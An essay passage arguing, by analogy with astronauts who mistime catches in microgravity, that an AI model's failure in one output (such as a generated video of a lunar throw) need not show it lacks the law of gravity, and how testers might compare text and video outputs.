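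### Knowing the law and acting on it

Scientific American's *Can't Get g Out of My Head* reports that astronauts in orbit reach too soon when catching a ball, even though they know they are in microgravity. In *Mental imagery of object motion in weightlessness*, astronauts imagined throwing a ball at a wall or ceiling and catching it on the rebound, under either Earth's gravity or weightlessness. Their imagined throws reproduced the qualitative differences between the two.

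Brain research suggests one reason why people can know the law of gravity and still mistime a catch. Jörges and López-Moliner describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the temporo-parietal junction, a brain region, made people worse at intercepting balls that fell with Earth's gravity, but not balls whose acceleration was reversed. Patients with damage to nearby regions showed a similar pattern. The expectation that guides a catch therefore seems to depend on particular brain areas, and being able to state Newton's law correctly need not change what those areas do.

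A machine's failure in one kind of output therefore doesn't show that the whole system lacks the law. The Neurolab astronauts could have calculated the ball's flight correctly, even though their catches alone might suggest that they had learned nothing beyond Earth's gravity. Success may not carry over either, since a model that writes down the right range for a lunar throw may still generate a video in which the ball lands in the wrong place.

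One reply is that this defence works for people because they can calculate a ball's path as well as catch it. A network that only predicts landing distances has no separate ability that could hold the law. If it wrongly predicts 10.2 metres for the standard throw on the Moon, it gives no other answer that could show it knew the law.

The reply is convincing for a small predictor trained from scratch, provided the tester gave it the value of gravity as an input and has ruled out measurement errors. It is weaker for larger networks, whose internal activity may contain information that doesn't affect the output. Wang and colleagues, for example, made a video model produce the correct gravity by editing that activity. The reply is also weaker for the humanoids, but for a different reason. They have only one kind of output, but a fall can result from weak ankles as well as from a wrong response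 to gravity.

Models that generate both text and video are more like the astronauts. A tester can ask such a model where a ball thrown on the Moon will land, then have it generate a video of the throw. If the written answer is right but the video is wrong, the model can use the law in text but fails to apply it to the motion.
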